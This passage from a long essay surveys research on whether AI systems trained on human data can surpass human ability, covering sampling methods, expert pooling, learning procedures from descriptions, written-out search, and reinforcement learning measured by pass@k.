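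Lowering the temperature sharpens probabilities one step at a time, which can favor a likely first step even when each answer that follows from it is unlikely. Suppose a model begins 60 percent of its answers with step A, which leads to six different conclusions, each accounting for 10 percent of all answers. It begins the other 40 percent with step B, which always leads to the same conclusion. Step-by-step sharpening favors A, although the most probable complete answer starts with B. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) instead sharpens the probabilities of complete answers. With this method, base models matched a leading form of RL on single attempts at reasoning problems, without further training or an outside signal. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) gets the same improvement more than ten times faster and presents this as support for the view that the reasoning ability is already latent in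 the base model. These results compare models with other models, so they don't show that a base model surpasses people, but they show that ordinary sampling understates what it has learned from them.

### Combining people who know different things

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, asked whether human performance is a ceiling for an imitator. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways an imitator can exceed human performance: skill denoising (the voting effect), skill selection and skill generalization. To control who knew what, the researchers built a fictional world of about 25,000 entities linked by 54,500 facts, such as who wrote a film or where somebody died. They copied the pattern of links from real data but invented every name, so that no model could know the answers beforehand. Simulated experts, each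 with an incomplete or partly false picture of this world, wrote short paragraphs about it. The researchers trained language models on these paragraphs, then tested the models on the true facts.

In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random share of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the rest. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 percent, the model got more than 80 percent right when it always gave its most probable answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. Choosing the most probable answer can work because there are many ways to be wrong. About 20 experts agree on the true answer, and the errors of the other 80 must be varied enough that no single wrong answer is as common.

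Selection requires diverse expertise. Here the experts know different subjects and write mostly about what they know. Even when each expert knew just 1 percent of the facts, the model was almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own subjects. Accuracy fell as they wrote more about other subjects.

Selection doesn't require a low temperature. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 10 percent in the other's, and each writes 90 percent of the text in their own field, with the other writing the rest. A model that imitates this text at temperature 1 is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the time in both fields, while each expert averages 50 percent across the two. The theorem about temperature 1 doesn't apply because it assumes that all experts are equally likely to comment on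 any question.

Generalization concerns questions that no single expert can answer, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received, when one expert knows the screenwriter and another knows the award. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step questions that some individual expert could answer. The model learned the single facts almost perfectly but scored only 34 percent on two-step questions that combined facts from different experts. Always giving the most common answer of the type requested, such as the most common award, scored 20 percent. More varied wording of the single facts raised the model's score to 37 percent, while varied wording of the two-step questions made no difference. Of the changes to the training data, adding more different two-step combinations helped most.

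The researchers also give a reason to expect a better result. Memorising the answers to the training questions takes one table entry per question, whereas combining facts takes one entry per fact plus some fixed overhead. A learner that prefers simple solutions should therefore start combining facts once the questions sufficiently outnumber them. With 80,000 questions and 54,500 facts, the experiment seems to meet this condition unless the overhead is very large, yet the model still failed on two thirds of the new questions. Its score rose above 60 percent when it could name the screenwriter before giving the award. Writing down this intermediate step splits the question into two facts, each of which some expert had stated.

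Selection stays inside the set of demonstrated answers, since each answer the model gives came from some expert. Denoising also stays inside that set at the level of single moves or facts, and it can work against originality. If only one player in a thousand finds a brilliant move, a low temperature makes that move even rarer than in the data. A whole game of popular moves may still be one that nobody has played, and the same shift from single moves to whole games complicated Heninger's chess example. Generalization produces answers outside the demonstrated set, but they stay within its span in the looser sense of recombination, because the model joins known facts through known relations.

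None of the three adds a relation or method the experts lacked. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover "skill discovery", and Zhang and colleagues say denoising is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert.

### Predicting what the writer didn't know

Another argument, which doesn't rely on pooling many people's knowledge, is that predicting a text, such as the doctor's report on the confused patient, can take more skill than writing it. In *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The author only had to multiply, but a model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it. Scientific papers likewise report results that their authors could not have predicted. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from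 If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars night after night without discovering the laws of its motion. A model that had to predict his journal would improve by learning those laws.

This is a good answer to the claim that imitation gives a model no incentive to exceed the people it imitates, but it doesn't show that training produces the extra ability. A reply to Yudkowsky's post points out that people would profit from predicting lottery numbers, but that doesn't mean they can. A network has limited capacity, and factoring large numbers would be a poor use of it if the only benefit were better predictions on a few web pages. Training also works by small improvements. It can gradually refine a network's idea of how Mars moves because each refinement makes predictions slightly better, but half a factoring algorithm is hardly better than none.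 Yudkowsky responds that he meant the post only to refute the supposed ceiling, and the critic agrees that there isn't one.

Models are better than people at the prediction task itself. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) asked 60 people to repeatedly guess the next piece of text from web pages. The participants were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for GPT-3, and practice helped little. Even a model about a thousandth the size of GPT-3 beat every participant. Nobody would call that small model a better thinker than the participants, so success on average text is weak evidence of ability on the difficult parts. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that such a lead may reflect stored knowledge and is compatible with poor planning.

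Chess offers a cleaner test, because written games include those of programs far stronger than any human. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 10 million games with Stockfish's evaluations of the moves, a total of 15 billion data points. Without searching ahead, the best network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, but it was weaker than Stockfish. So imitation can give a network much of a superhuman teacher's strength, at least when the teacher grades the alternatives as well as choosing a move.

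Game records alone seem to do less to raise a model to the level of the players it imitates. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess model that learned only by prediction and plays at a rating of 1837. Its developers continued the training on games alone and then adapted the model to 14 individual players. Before any adaptation to the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, it already predicted 54.1 percent of his moves in unseen games, yet it played at only 1886. Evidently, a model can predict most of a grandmaster's moves without finding the ones that account for his strength. Adapting the model to individual players improved its predictions for 13 of the 14, by at most 3.2 percentage points, and changed its rating by no more than 40 points.

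*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment close to the Brahe example. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planetary positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. They then trained it further on the gravitational forces and searched for the formula that best described its answers. They found a different nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The model would have predicted the position of Mars better than Brahe did, but it had not found Newton's law of gravitation.

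In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of this failure to the network's design. The original model had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn from scratch which ones were neighbours. Liu and colleagues gave their network continuous coordinates and added noise to its training inputs to make it robust to its own errors. When the network could see many past positions, it fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it represented Newtonian forces instead. Both solutions predict orbits, so the researchers' choice of how many past positions to show the network, rather than training for accurate prediction, determined which one it learned. That choice drew on the knowledge that a planet's next position depends only on its recent motion.

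The evidence from real experimental results is mixed. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested models on pairs of abstracts, one genuine and one with altered findings. The models chose the abstract to which they assigned the higher probability and were right 81.4 percent of the time, compared with 63.4 percent for 171 neuroscience experts. Base models did better than versions tuned for conversation, so the ability came from imitation rather than later training. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, and tests found no sign that they had memorised the abstracts. This is probably the best evidence that predicting human text can give a model better scientific judgement than individual specialists have, though recognising the true result among two is much easier than coming up with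 it.

Harder formats reduce the advantage. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested predictions of the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models scored between 14 and 26 percent, and human experts scored about 20 percent. The experts were better at judging which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80 percent on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent however confident they were. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), leading models of the time did no better than chance at predicting which of two research ideas would work better, even with access to earlier papers.

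The newest models can partly predict experimental results. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked twelve of them to predict how experimental conditions would rank by measured result, with up to eight hours to search and compute. These models have had much more than imitation training, and the best reached an average rank correlation of 0.478, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. The researchers chose most of the public tasks partly for their difficulty, but nearly all the systems also beat chance on 16 unpublished experiments chosen without regard to any model's score. The models' rankings agreed with one another more than with the measurements (0.52 against 0.33), which the researchers attribute to shared rules of thumb. A vote among these models would keep their shared errors.

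## Do models learn procedures from text that describes them?

Pooling what many people know can make an imitator better than any one of them, but it doesn't supply a method that all of them lacked. The main objection to the closure claim relies instead on methods that human text describes, such as the sieve of Eratosthenes. This objection works only if training on a description of a method enables a model to carry out the method, not just describe it.

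The mathematician George Pólya's book *How to Solve It* (1945) illustrates the difference between knowing a piece of advice and being able to use it. One of its many suggestions for solving problems is to work backwards from the goal. Pólya applies this to a puzzle about fetching exactly six quarts of water from a river with a nine-quart pail and a four-quart pail. The large pail would hold six quarts if it had been full and three quarts were then poured into the small pail. The small pail has room for only three if it already holds one. To get that one quart, you fill the large pail and use it to fill the small one twice, emptying the small one each time. One quart is left in the large pail, and you pour it into the small one. Anyone can memorise "work backwards" and still not find these steps, because the skill includes seeing that the advice suits this puzzle and choosing which earlier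 state to aim for.

For a language model, the gap could be wider still, because training rewards it for predicting the words of a recipe. It could learn to recite the recipe perfectly without being able to follow it. Following a recipe in the prompt is easier, because the model can look back at it at every step, but a user who supplies the right recipe has already done part of the work by choosing it. The closure debate is mostly about recipes the model saw in training and has to recall for itself.

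### The documents behind an answer

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of this in two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. To find which pretraining documents had made a given answer more likely, they used influence functions, which estimate how much the answer's probability would change if a document had counted slightly more in training. Measuring a document's effect directly would require retraining the model without it and comparing the results, which is impossible to do for millions of documents.

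"Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models" ranked 5 million passages from pretraining text by their influence on two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The mathematical questions were simple: two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of the line through two points, and linear equations. The models wrote out their steps. For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential passages 55 percent of the time for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero.

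For 13 of the 20 sums, a partial search of the sample found passages containing the result of an individual step, but these ranked below the 500 most influential. The influential passages were more often about the method. Passages giving the slope formula, as code or in mathematical notation, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A passage that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. Most pairs of factual questions had no such overlap.

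The main weakness is that the 5 million passages sampled are a small part of the pretraining text, so the models might depend on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers, and I see no reason to disagree.

 

A bigger limitation for the closure question is that the influential passages included worked calculations with other numbers as well as general formulas. The study therefore distinguishes using a method from looking up an answer, but it doesn't show whether models learned the method from descriptions or from demonstrations.

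### Programs that a model has only read

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, made that separation in a controlled experiment. They generated short Python functions that turn one whole number into another through a random series of arithmetic operations, loops and conditions. The functions were new, so no model could have encountered them before. Suppose a function called Zibble triples a number, subtracts 4 and drops any minus sign. The model is trained on this definition as code, then tested on what Zibble returns for 1 without being shown the definition. To answer correctly (with 1), it must recall the definition and carry it out.

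The training had two stages. In the first, the model was trained on the code of 100 functions with 30 worked examples of each. In the second, it was trained on the code of 100 other functions without any examples. The test covered only this second group. Qwen3-14B, an openly available model with 14 billion parameters, gave the right result 37 percent of the time. It scored zero before training, and either stage alone brought little or no improvement.

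The model could therefore run a particular function from a description alone, but only after it had learned from demonstrations of other functions what to do with descriptions. This counts against the view that a model needs a demonstration of each procedure it uses, and also against the view that including a method in the training text is enough. Qwen3's pretraining had already included a great deal of code, and the model could run functions like these more reliably when their code was in the prompt. It probably lacked the habit of recalling a definition from its name and applying it.

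Training a model five times on one definition worked as well as training it on up to 100 examples of the function in use. That comparison doesn't count the first stage of training, which both groups of models received. Definitions in Python worked better than equivalent descriptions in English, though the advantage was smaller for larger models. The training worked well only when the definitions appeared after varied wordings of the request. Models could also run combinations of two functions that they had learned separately, but only GPT-4o, the largest model in the experiment, could do so without writing out the steps.

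An experiment with ciphers bears most directly on the closure claim. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Web pages contain many examples with a shift of 13 and far fewer with other shifts. Cook and colleagues invented three variations on well-known ciphers and trained GPT-4o on examples with a similar imbalance. Its accuracy depended heavily on the shift. When they instead trained it on ordinary programming problems and then on the cipher's code, its accuracy varied much less. The code determines the result for every shift, including those rare in the examples, and the model used some of that information. Training on both the code and the unbalanced examples gave the best results.

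The method also worked outside programming. The researchers wrote 200 small artificial grammars, with rules such as the order of subject, verb and object and the position of adjectives. They gave the models example sentences for half of the grammars and only the rules for the other half. After both stages, the models wrote sentences in the grammars they had only read about, without first writing out any reasoning, and these sentences were valid far more often than random strings of words. After either stage alone, their sentences were valid about as often as the random strings.

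The experiment was designed to rule out demonstrations of the tested functions, so the score of 37 percent is good evidence that models can learn a procedure from its description. However, all these procedures are simple, and 37 percent is a low score for simple procedures.

### Whether code teaches more than coding

If training on code gave models a general ability to follow procedures, models trained on more of it should do better at many unrelated tasks. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) tested this in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* by training small models (374 million parameters) on different mixtures of code and English. In one series, they kept the total at 132 billion tokens (pieces of text) and raised the share of code from zero to 90 percent. In another, they kept the amount of English the same and added code, up to an equal amount.

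Code helped most with tasks that have a formal output, such as translating sentences like "A hedgehog ate the cake" into logical formulas that identify who did what to whom. The test sentences used familiar words and phrases in positions where they had not appeared during training. On the harder sentences, in the version of the task with simpler formulas, the trend line rose by 14.7 percentage points from no code to all code when the total amount of training text was fixed, and at a rate of 16.5 points when the code was extra. The share of formulas with balanced brackets hardly changed, so the improvement did not come merely from learning to close brackets. Code also helped with multi-digit arithmetic, but with a fixed total the benefit peaked when code made up 40 to 50 percent of the text.

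Models trained on more code did worse at other tasks: turning active sentences into passive ones, finding the shared meaning of word parts, understanding what a speaker implies, and answering general knowledge questions. A lack of English does not fully explain the drop on the active-to-passive task, where models that received extra code did worse than models that received the same amount of extra English.

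So code mainly helped with tasks that resemble code. This is weak evidence for a general ability to carry out whatever procedure a text describes, although models this small may be unable to develop one. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It trained models on abstract data generated by simple algorithms before showing them any ordinary text, which improved what they later learned from language, code and mathematics. People wrote the algorithms, but the data contained no human solutions to copy, so models can learn at least some useful skills in handling information without human demonstrations.

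### Rules that contradict habit

A model that gives the right output for a Python program may be following Python's rules, or it may be relying on the many similar programs it has read. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules to distinguish between these. In its test, PLSemanticsBench, the prompt contains a program in a small C-like language and a complete set of formal rules for running it, and the model has to give the final value of every variable.

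In the swapped version, familiar symbols exchange meanings, so + subtracts, − adds, and < means "greater than". In the new-symbol version, the operations stay the same, but characters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords. Both versions require the model to follow the supplied rules, but only the swapped version's rules conflict with the meanings the model has already learned. Ordinary programs are a weak test of rule-following because a model can run them without the rules. GPT-5-mini ran every one of the short human-written programs correctly without being given any.

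The table gives the percentage of programs for which each of three of the stronger models got every final value right. People wrote the short programs, which have a median length of 19 lines. A program randomly generated the long ones, which have a median length of 794 lines and contain deeply nested loops and conditions.

| Model | Short: usual | Short: swapped | Short: new symbols | Long: usual | Long: swapped | Long: new symbols |
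|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 | 55 | 17 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 | 69 | 39 | 47 |

QwQ's fall from 98 to 7 percent was typical of the weaker models. Misreading the rules doesn't explain the drop, because in a separate multiple-choice test most of the eleven models almost always matched each formal rule to its English description, even with the swapped meanings. They could identify what a rule meant but didn't apply it, just as someone can know Pólya's advice and still not solve the puzzle. Asking models to reason step by step didn't fix this. When Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, wrote out its reasoning, it reached 75 percent or slightly more with the usual meanings but only 2 or 3 percent with the swapped ones.

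On short programs, most models did much better with unfamiliar symbols than with familiar symbols whose meanings had changed. So they could follow new rules fairly well when old habits didn't interfere. This is a mixed result for the closure debate, because new theories often keep old words but change the rules for using them. For example, hyperbolic geometry still has lines and parallels, and a model with strong Euclidean habits could easily revert to Euclidean rules halfway through a proof.

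Gemini 2.5 Pro almost completely overcame the habit on short programs but not on long ones. A long program takes a median of 190 steps to run. If errors occur independently, a model that gets 99.8 percent of steps right will finish 190 steps without an error 68 percent of the time, and one that gets 99.5 percent right will do so only 39 percent of the time. Those figures nearly match Gemini's scores on long programs with the usual and the swapped meanings, so a very slight pull from habit at each step could explain the whole difference between the two scores. The steps must also be harder in the long programs, since at 99.5 percent per step Gemini would have got about 90 percent of the short programs right instead of 98.

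All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. Performance also varies so much among the eleven that the paper's title fits some much better than others. A model with access to a computer could avoid the problem by turning the supplied rules into a program.

### Search written out as text

Search could take a model furthest from its examples, because it can find solutions that the searcher had no idea of at the start. But most written solutions leave the search out. A textbook proof, for example, goes straight from the assumptions to the conclusion and omits the approaches that failed.

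*Stream of Search (SoS)*, by Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), restores failed attempts to the training text. It uses Countdown, a game in which players add, subtract, multiply and divide given numbers to reach a target. Four numbers form 6 pairs, and each pair allows 4 operations, so there are 24 possible first moves, then 12 second moves and 4 final ones, or up to 1,152 sequences. One problem in the paper is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. A solution with no failed attempts has three lines: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, and 98 − 80 = 18.

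The written search for the same problem is much longer. It first tries 74 − 44 = 30, which leaves 24, 36 and 30, and labels this position so that it can return to it. It then records four other first moves, including 44 − 36 = 8 and 74 − 24 = 50. Next it returns to the labeled position and tries several continuations, including 36 − 24 = 12, which leaves 30 and 12. It explores the other first moves, but none reaches the target. Finally it returns to 30 and 12 and subtracts to get 18. The text includes every choice, dead end and return, so a model that learns to predict the text has to predict these steps too.

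The researchers used 12 simple search strategies to generate 500,000 such records, only 57 percent of which reach the target. They trained a model with 250 million parameters on these records alone, and an identical model on 500,000 correct solutions. The model trained on search records, including the failed searches, solved 51 percent of new problems, while the model trained only on correct solutions solved 26 percent.

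The model did slightly worse than the average of the strategies it imitated, which is understandable because it did its own arithmetic and made about two mistakes per search, while the strategies had a computer to do theirs. It didn't just copy one strategy. The positions it visited overlapped most with those of a strategy that follows each line of play as deep as it can, but that overlap was only 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1.

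After further training that rewarded correct solutions, the models solved about 36 percent of the problems that had gone unsolved when the researchers generated the data. Another of the 12 strategies might have solved those problems, so this figure is less impressive than it sounds. The models also solved about 4 percent of a set of problems that none of the 12 strategies had solved. That share is small, but it can't come from copying a successful search, because the records contained none for those problems.

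With five starting numbers, the written record of a single search can run to 60,000 tokens. A model that learns from such records is still learning from demonstrations, though they demonstrate a process. Gandhi and colleagues did not test whether a model could learn to search from a textbook chapter on search algorithms.

### Habits that come before the reward

Search records for Countdown are easy to generate, but models trained on ordinary text have to learn search habits from whatever examples people have written. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found large differences in how well models had picked up these habits. They gave two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same RL training on Countdown. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60 percent and Llama about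 30.

The researchers looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking a result, abandoning an approach that isn't working (backtracking), setting an intermediate goal, and working backwards from the target. Even before RL, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. To test whether this caused the difference, they first trained Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions, written by another model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), that displayed the habits. After the same RL as before, Llama did as well as Qwen or better.

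Two controls help show what Llama learned. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at 30 to 35 percent, so room for longer answers was not enough to improve it. When they used only examples that displayed the habits but ended in a wrong answer, Llama improved just as much as with correct examples. This suggests that Llama learned the habits themselves. It could hardly have improved by memorising solutions, since the examples contained no correct ones.

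The habits can also come from more general text. Gandhi and colleagues examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages and found that backtracking and checking were rare. They then selected one set of pages that showed the habits and another that showed almost none, and had a model rewrite both sets in the same question-and-answer format. They trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of one set or the other. After RL on Countdown, the version trained on pages with the habits matched Qwen, while the other improved little. Of these experiments, this one is closest to real pretraining, and it suggests that a small amount of human text can supply the habits if it shows people using them. However, the evidence comes from one game and small models, and other tasks may depend on other habits.

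Pretraining on ordinary text produces some of this behaviour. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) reports tests on partly trained versions of OLMo-2, a family of models whose training stages are public. As pretraining went on, the models got better at pointing out errors in reasoning, and on one programming task they also learned to correct them. Here too, the models could point out a problem before they could fix it.

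The most visible sign of backtracking in current models is the word "wait", as in "Wait, is that correct?" In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word through the training history of many models. They found 18 cases in which developers had applied RL directly to a base model that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on a set of competition problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the word remained almost absent. One of these models wrote it four times in 2.4 million tokens. These results count against the common view that the word's frequent appearance during RL shows that models discovered self-correction by trial and error.

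Models usually picked up the word from their training data. In OLMo-3, it appeared at most 0.04 times per thousand tokens during the main part of pretraining, then rose to about 4 per thousand during mid-training, a later stage whose data included written-out reasoning. Of 14 models that didn't use the word at first and were then trained on examples of reasoning, 13 began using it. These comparisons show at which stage models picked up the word, but not which documents were responsible.

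However, a model can check its work and backtrack without writing "wait". Gandhi's team found plenty of checking and backtracking in a Qwen2.5 model, while Kou's team found that Qwen2.5 base models almost never write the word. During RL on Countdown, Qwen stopped announcing its checks and tried one combination after another until it reached the target. The history of the word therefore doesn't settle where the behaviour comes from. Counting the behaviour itself can also be unreliable, because Kou's team found that language models judging which passages contained a revision could reverse the trend that human judges saw. A language model also counted the habits in the Countdown study, but that study's main conclusions rest on game scores, which need no judge.

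Reward then changes how models use these habits. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), for example, RL left total backtracking about the same but shifted it towards problems the model could solve.

### Advice on how to be creative

Pólya also recommends two of the habits in the Countdown study, setting intermediate goals and working backwards, but Llama learned them from solutions that used them. Cook's team used descriptions, but these were exact definitions that take no judgement to apply. Neither study shows whether reading general advice about discovery, or accounts of how scientists and artists worked, makes a model better at solving new problems.

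There are reasons to expect some benefit. Books like Pólya's follow each piece of advice with problems that illustrate it, much as the first stage of Cook's training paired code with examples. A model that has learned how some pieces of advice relate to their examples might then apply others that it has only read. The cipher experiment also shows that a description can correct the bias of a narrow set of examples, and published accounts of discovery are a narrow set because they mostly describe successes.

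But advice of this kind is much harder to use than code. Even for simple arithmetic functions, English descriptions worked less well than Python. A model given the advice "drop an assumption and see what survives" still has to choose which assumption to drop, and a theory may have dozens. The advice shortens the search only if the model can also judge which choices are promising, and that judgement may come from practice that no text records.

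To separate these possibilities, researchers could train four copies of a model on the same text, adding descriptions of a heuristic to one, solved problems that use it to another, both to the third and neither to the last. The test problems would need the heuristic but otherwise have little in common with the solved ones. Researchers could then compare how many attempts each copy needs. If the descriptions cut the average from a million attempts to a thousand, they would provide about 10 bits of guidance, in Achille and Soatto's terms. But the training text of existing models already includes Pólya and his many imitators, so researchers would have to filter such descriptions out of the pretraining text from the beginning, or invent a family of puzzles with its own heuristic.

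## Does trial and error build strategies the human data lacked?

A method learned from text produces candidates, but something still has to determine which are good. Richard Sutton argues, as The Decoder reported in 2026, that discovery takes variation (producing different options), evaluation (testing them) and selective retention (keeping what works). Evolution, the scientific method, planning and RL all work this way, but a purely generative model only does the first part. Its good output usually owes its quality to the material it imitates, and it has no way to test whether its new output is good. Such a model could still produce something both new and good, but Sutton argues that it would be lost because nothing would pick it out from the rest.

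David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, made a related argument with Sutton in the 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. The essay argues that human data can't contain theorems and technologies that nobody has found yet, so AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. It also warns that imitators inherit mistaken beliefs. A system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from one to the other by testing ideas against the world. A vote among the people being imitated can't remove errors that they all share.

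One reply is that human data also supplies much of what evaluation needs. People created the rules of Go, the proof checker Lean and the practice of testing programs, and a model that has learned about them can write a test, run it and discard whatever fails. Sutton largely accepts this. He limits his criticism to "ordinary" generative AI, which doesn't evaluate its output as it runs, and calls systems such as AlphaGo, AlphaProof and the programming agent Claude Code "capable of true creativity and true discovery". Few of the strongest systems of late 2026 are ordinary in this sense. It is less clear how far evaluation can go without a decisive test like a proof checker. Even in mathematics, a proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid but can't judge whether the theorem was worth proving.

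The remaining disagreement is about whether RL should start from imitation. In the interview with Sutton, Patel suggested that imitation gives a model reasonable first approaches to a problem, so some of its attempts succeed and RL can reinforce them. Sutton replied that a belief is a useful starting point only if there is a truth to check it against, and that imitation provides none. But he granted that mathematics is different, because a system there can have the goal of finding a proof. That leaves a mostly historical objection, that researchers who start from human knowledge get attached to it and methods that learn from experience overtake theirs.

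### Go, chess and formal proof

AlphaGo's developers first trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong players, until it predicted the next move correctly 57 percent of the time. They then had the network play against earlier versions of itself and made the winning moves more likely. The resulting network beat the imitative network in more than 80 percent of games. Another network learned from such games to estimate who was winning. During play, AlphaGo looked ahead, using the imitative network to suggest moves and the estimating network to judge positions.

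In March 2016, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Its move 37 in the second game was one that it estimated a human would play with a probability of one in 10,000. Training on human games had therefore left the move possible but very unlikely, and a program that always played the most probable human move would not have chosen it. AlphaGo found the move through search, and the evaluation it had learned from self-play supported it.

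AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games. It started with random moves, and after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. Its developers trained a similar network on human games, and that network predicted professionals' moves better but played worse. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, and later dropped some of them for new ones. It learned about ladders, a capturing pattern that beginners meet early, surprisingly late. Searching ahead during play raised the fully trained version's rating from about 3,000 to about 5,200. AlphaZero then applied the same approach to chess and the Japanese game shogi. In all these games, people supplied the rules, the definition of winning and the search algorithm, but no examples of good play. If a strategy counts as new when nobody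 demonstrated it, these programs found new ones.

AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, did need examples, because random symbols almost never form a proof, whereas even a random game of Go ends with a winner. Its developers trained a language model on code, mathematical text and human-written Lean proofs, then had it attempt millions of problems that another model had translated into Lean. It learned from every attempt that Lean accepted. According to Silver and Sutton's essay, it started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more. For difficult problems, it made up many variants and trained on those first. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest one. As Patel said it would, imitation made early success likely enough for the model to then learn from feedback.

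### What many attempts reveal

Developers now give language models the same kind of feedback, mostly on mathematics and programming problems. Researchers disagree about whether this training builds new strategies, as self-play did in Go, or only makes a model more likely to produce solutions that its base model already produced occasionally.

Most of them test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 0.001, that chance is 1.6 percent with 16 attempts and about 64 percent with 1,024. If RL only makes rare solutions common, the base model should therefore catch up as k grows, but it should stay behind if RL builds something new.

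*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models from two families with their RL-trained versions on mathematics benchmarks ranging from grade-school problems to competitions. The RL models did better at k = 1, with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. One RL model led by nearly 30 percent at k = 1 and still fell behind. On a benchmark called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its RL version at k = 128. Programming and visual reasoning showed the same pattern.

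A model can get more accurate overall and also lose the ability to solve some problems. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* that RL can push success rates towards 100% on some problems and towards zero on others. Here is an example with two problems.

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
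| Base model | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues also found that the base models assigned reasonable probabilities to the RL models' solutions, which suggests that those solutions were already within the base models' range. In contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions enabled it to solve problems it couldn't solve before. So in these experiments imitation widened a model's range while trial and error narrowed it, the opposite of what one would expect from Sutton's argument. However, the stronger model may have gained its skill through RL, and Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current RL methods.

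A model can also score well by luck when k is large. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have p = 0.001 and reach 64 percent at k = 1,024. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are right, and by this measure RL helps at every k.

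This weakens the case against RL but doesn't refute it. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and five of six AIME problems. The base models also overtook the RL models on programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

### Learning from problems that never pay

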